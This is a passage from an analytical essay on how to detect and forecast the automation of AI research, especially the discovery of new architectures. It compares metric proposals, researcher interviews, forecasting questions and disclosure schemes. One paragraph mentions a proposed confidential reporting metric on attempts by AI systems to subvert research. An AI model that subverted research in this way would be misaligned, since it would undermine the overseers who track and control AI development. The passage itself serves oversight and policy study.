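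|---|---|---|---|
| Compute efficiency | Scores of models trained with different amounts of compute, year by year | Low to moderate | Shows faster progress, but not whether architecture, data or scale caused it |
| Tests of AI research skills | Agents' results on set tasks, with human scores and times | Low | An early sign, if the tasks include choosing ideas |
| Agents against people and mixed teams | All three kinds of team working on the same tasks | Low to moderate | Shows whether people still improve the search |
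| AI's part in major decisions | A questionnaire at each approval, such as for a large training run | High | Could record who proposed a new layer |
| Researchers' time | Software that logs activities, one of them "architecture and system design" | Low to moderate | Shows whether people still do the designing |
| Division of compute | A label for every job on the company's chips | High | Shows a shift toward running agents |

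None of the paper's 14 metrics tracks the number of new architectures or where a design came from. Compute efficiency comes closest, but it is not in the paper's table of priorities, which favours metrics that others have neglected. The paper also sets no thresholds.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that many of their metrics lag behind events. They also describe how the metrics would mislead if AI did everything except choose the direction of research. The metrics would then show almost complete automation, while progress stayed near its old pace. If AI later took over that last task, progress could speed up dramatically with hardly any change in the metrics. In architecture research, the last task might be deciding what a new layer should do.

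*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report on CSET's workshop, gives two better measures for architecture: the fraction of improvements for which AI would deserve first authorship, and how a lab divides its compute between experiments designed by people and those designed by AI. The first would measure agents' contribution almost directly if it were applied to the layers of a lab's next large model. The report also describes successive levels of benchmarks, from engineering through experiments and ideas to research strategy. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for ideas or research strategy. Their example of a test for ideas, in which an AI has to find ways to lower another model's training loss, is close to what METR and Prime Intellect have since done with the nanoGPT speedrun.

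| List | What it would observe | Who could observe it | How early | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newman | Breakthroughs, wider abilities, adoption, spending | The public | Before AGI, but perhaps after research has sped up | Nearly all signs by the end of 2026 |
| Forethought | Software progress and a test of agents | The lab | After a doubling, or before it with the test | Three years' progress in 18 months, or about half of the test tasks |
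| Toner and colleagues | General abilities, research benchmarks, company records | The public for most benchmarks, companies for the rest | Benchmarks early, records late | None |
| Chan, Padarath and colleagues | 14 metrics | Mostly companies | Mostly late | None |

The lists are not fully independent. Newman helped organise CSET's workshop, and Toner took part in the workshop and survey that informed the GovAI paper. The lists' agreement that outsiders need better data from inside the companies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four independent sources would be.

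### Why the same evidence supports opposite views

At CSET's workshop, participants often talked past each other because they pictured automation differently. In one scenario, AI does a growing share of research, each gain speeds up the next, and obstacles are soon overcome. In another, automation spreads in the same way but the returns run out. In a third, AI never learns certain tasks, and these limit how fast research can go. In the fourth, people keep discovering new kinds of work that progress requires and AI can't yet do.

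Suppose agents take over four fifths of the work of finding architectures and do it almost instantly, while people still decide what to try. The work then goes five times as fast, which all four pictures allow. According to the first, agents will soon learn to decide what to try as well, while the third holds that fivefold is the limit. Data collected up to that point can't show which is right.

Toner and colleagues give a similar example. In 2025 the best models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress blamed a lack of general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools that somebody would soon fix. The two camps disagree just as much about successes. When AI automates more tasks, the fast-progress camp expects those tasks to help automate the rest, while the slow-progress camp thinks the easy tasks are running out.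 Because each camp has a reason to expect events to return to its forecast, the report concludes that it may be hard to detect an extreme outcome in advance or to rule one out.

Secrecy also makes warning signs harder to spot. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from February 2026, predicts that the automation of AI research will happen mostly out of public view, and not as one recognisable event.

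Different starting beliefs are less of a problem. In a November podcast episode, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave a probability of about 20% to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gave more than 50%. If both accepted that some sign had a likelihood ratio of 20, seeing it would raise Erdil's probability to 83% and Kokotajlo's to at least 95%. The camps at the workshop would not move this close together, because they would give the same sign different ratios. Each camp could write down beforehand how probable it considers a particular sign, such as an agent-designed layer appearing in a major model by a certain date. The outcome would then reduce one camp's credibility more than the other's.

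### Twenty-five researchers and their milestones

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 of the 182 researchers invited. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had formerly worked at one, nine were at universities, and five were at other companies or nonprofits.

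Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and followed 14 core questions, which covered how AI would speed up AI research, whether companies would release models that could do it, and what the risks were. One was about milestones that might indicate a rapid acceleration, and the interviewer often asked what evidence would change the person's mind. Signs of acceleration came up in 22 of the 25 interviews. The most common was better coding, with eight mentions.

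| Milestone | Who named it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Top results in mathematics and coding competitions | Company researcher | Reached by the time of the interviews |
| Tasks that take a person 40 hours | Company researcher | Unknown, since METR can't measure reliably beyond 16 hours |
| 10,000 lines of code, all correct | Professor | No agreed test, though agents write most of the code at Anthropic |
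| AI trains a 7-billion-parameter model almost alone | Nonprofit researcher | No clear public case, though agents have run whole experiments on smaller models |
| An AI's idea for a new kind of post-training works at 30 billion parameters | PhD student | No clear public case |
| An AI's idea makes pretraining much more efficient | PhD student | Only in small models |
| Models can judge research ideas in an unfamiliar field | Researcher at a large technology company | Mixed results |
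| Researchers become ten times as productive | Nonprofit researcher | Not shown |
| Companies keep their most advanced models to themselves | Forecaster | Partly, since companies use unreleased models in research |

The PhD student's milestones are the most relevant to architecture. The post-training milestone specifies a size of 30 billion parameters, about 23 times the size at which Liu and colleagues tested CFDN. The pretraining milestone requires only a significant margin. Recursive's system has reached it in a very small model if 1.3-fold counts as significant, but no published result is close if the student meant 10-fold. The student expected it within one or two years, so the deadline is around September 2027.

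The 40-hour milestone could pass without anyone being able to confirm it, because 40 hours is beyond the reliable range of METR's tasks. The researcher who named the milestone thought that reaching it might take five more doublings at about four months each, which would put it in spring 2027.

The evidence conflicts on how well AI judges research ideas. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would score better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts. In the tests by Si and colleagues, the best model was barely better than chance on ideas without results. This skill matters because 15 of the 25 researchers distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad.

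The sample can't show what AI researchers in general believe. Only 14% of those invited took part. Seven participants came from a search for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and ten came through recommendations and personal contacts. One person identified the themes in the transcripts, with no second reader to check them, and a language model assigned people to the categories in the charts. The counts are also hard to reconcile. The paper's summary reports that 17 of 25 expected companies to reserve advanced research models increasingly for internal use, but in the results only half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected this. Most of the specific milestones came from a single person.

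The interviews are more useful as a record of disagreement. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while those at universities more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers have the best view of the evidence, but they also have money and careers at stake. Field and colleagues quote participants who cite each of these as a reason for the disagreement.

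### Milestones reached without the expected acceleration

AI systems have become much better at coding since those interviews, but the public frontier of AI capability has advanced at roughly its old pace. The usual explanation is that agents must write correct code to discover architectures quickly, but they also need good ideas and compute to test them. One could instead conclude that coding ability was a poor warning sign.

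A necessary condition must appear if the claim is true, so its likelihood ratio is 1 divided by the probability that it would appear even if the claim were false. If agents had an 80% chance of becoming good programmers without any acceleration in architecture discovery, the ratio is 1.25. Seeing them become good programmers would then raise a forecaster's probability for the claim from 20% to 24%, while seeing them fail would have let her reject it. Five independent signs with the same ratio would raise her probability from 20% to 43%, but coding skill, the ability to complete long tasks and doing a large share of a lab's work are far from independent.

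The reply becomes an excuse if people use it only after a milestone has passed. Anyone who names a warning sign should therefore say at the outset whether it is necessary, sufficient or neither, and how long its effect may take to appear. For architecture, one or two generations of large models seems a fair limit, since a new design usually has to wait for a new training run.

Some people think AI is already accelerating progress. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites METR's review of Anthropic as evidence that the speedup is already dramatic. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away, but he now expects it by 2030. He changed his mind largely because of AI's progress in fields where a program can check the answer, and architecture research is not one of them.

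### Forecasting questions

Expert surveys rarely cover invention. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Their forecasts gave several milestones each at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028, including building a payment-processing website and fine-tuning a language model. An agent could do both by following known methods.

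A public bet between the computer scientists Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush comes closer to a warning sign set in advance. Frankle wins if a transformer-like model still holds the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. However, "transformer-like" is unclear now that several leading models use full attention in only a minority of their layers. The bet also doesn't depend on whether people or AI invented the successor.

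A forecasting question about discovery by agents would have to specify who proposed the design, how large the model is and how much the design helps. One example is whether, by the end of 2027, a company will release a model of at least 30 billion parameters in which most layers use a mechanism that an agent first proposed, along with a matched-compute comparison that shows a multiplier of at least 1.3. If the weights were public, anyone could check the model's size and layers, but forecasters would have to rely on the company's word that an agent first proposed the mechanism.

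### Proposals for reporting

Participants in CSET's workshop did not agree on firm recommendations, but they generally favoured more transparency. Toner and colleagues suggest that companies disclose sensitive details to the government and a general account to the public. They also suggest protecting employees who report dangerous but legal activities, because most existing protections cover only illegal conduct. Disclosure could be voluntary or compulsory, but a drawback of compulsory rules is that companies that now share information informally might let their lawyers decide what to release.

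Chan, Padarath and colleagues want governments to set up confidential reporting, possibly limited to industry-wide totals, for four metrics: AI's role in major decisions, attempts by AI systems to subvert research, how compute is divided, and the share of research spending that goes to compute. They want outside groups to estimate what they can from public sources and to check the companies' figures, because a company that feared regulation might understate how much it had automated.

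In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, an Anthropic co-founder and senior researchers at Microsoft and Meta signed, in a personal capacity, a paper urgently calling for more transparency about the automation of AI research, according to the Greek news report *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (InfoCom, 2026). OpenAI went further and called for a legal duty to publish data on this automation, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports. It also released its own figures, including a record number of experiments per researcher in August. OpenAI notes that this rise coincided with greater use of agents and more available compute, so the number alone doesn't show what agents contributed.

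For architecture, a short form would be enough. With each new flagship model, a company could list its changes to the layers. For each change, it could state whether a person or an agent first proposed it, and give the compute multiplier and the model sizes at which it measured the gain. An auditor could see the full list, and the public could see only the number of changes and the share that agents first proposed. Competitors would learn little from those two figures, and forecasters could track them across model generations.
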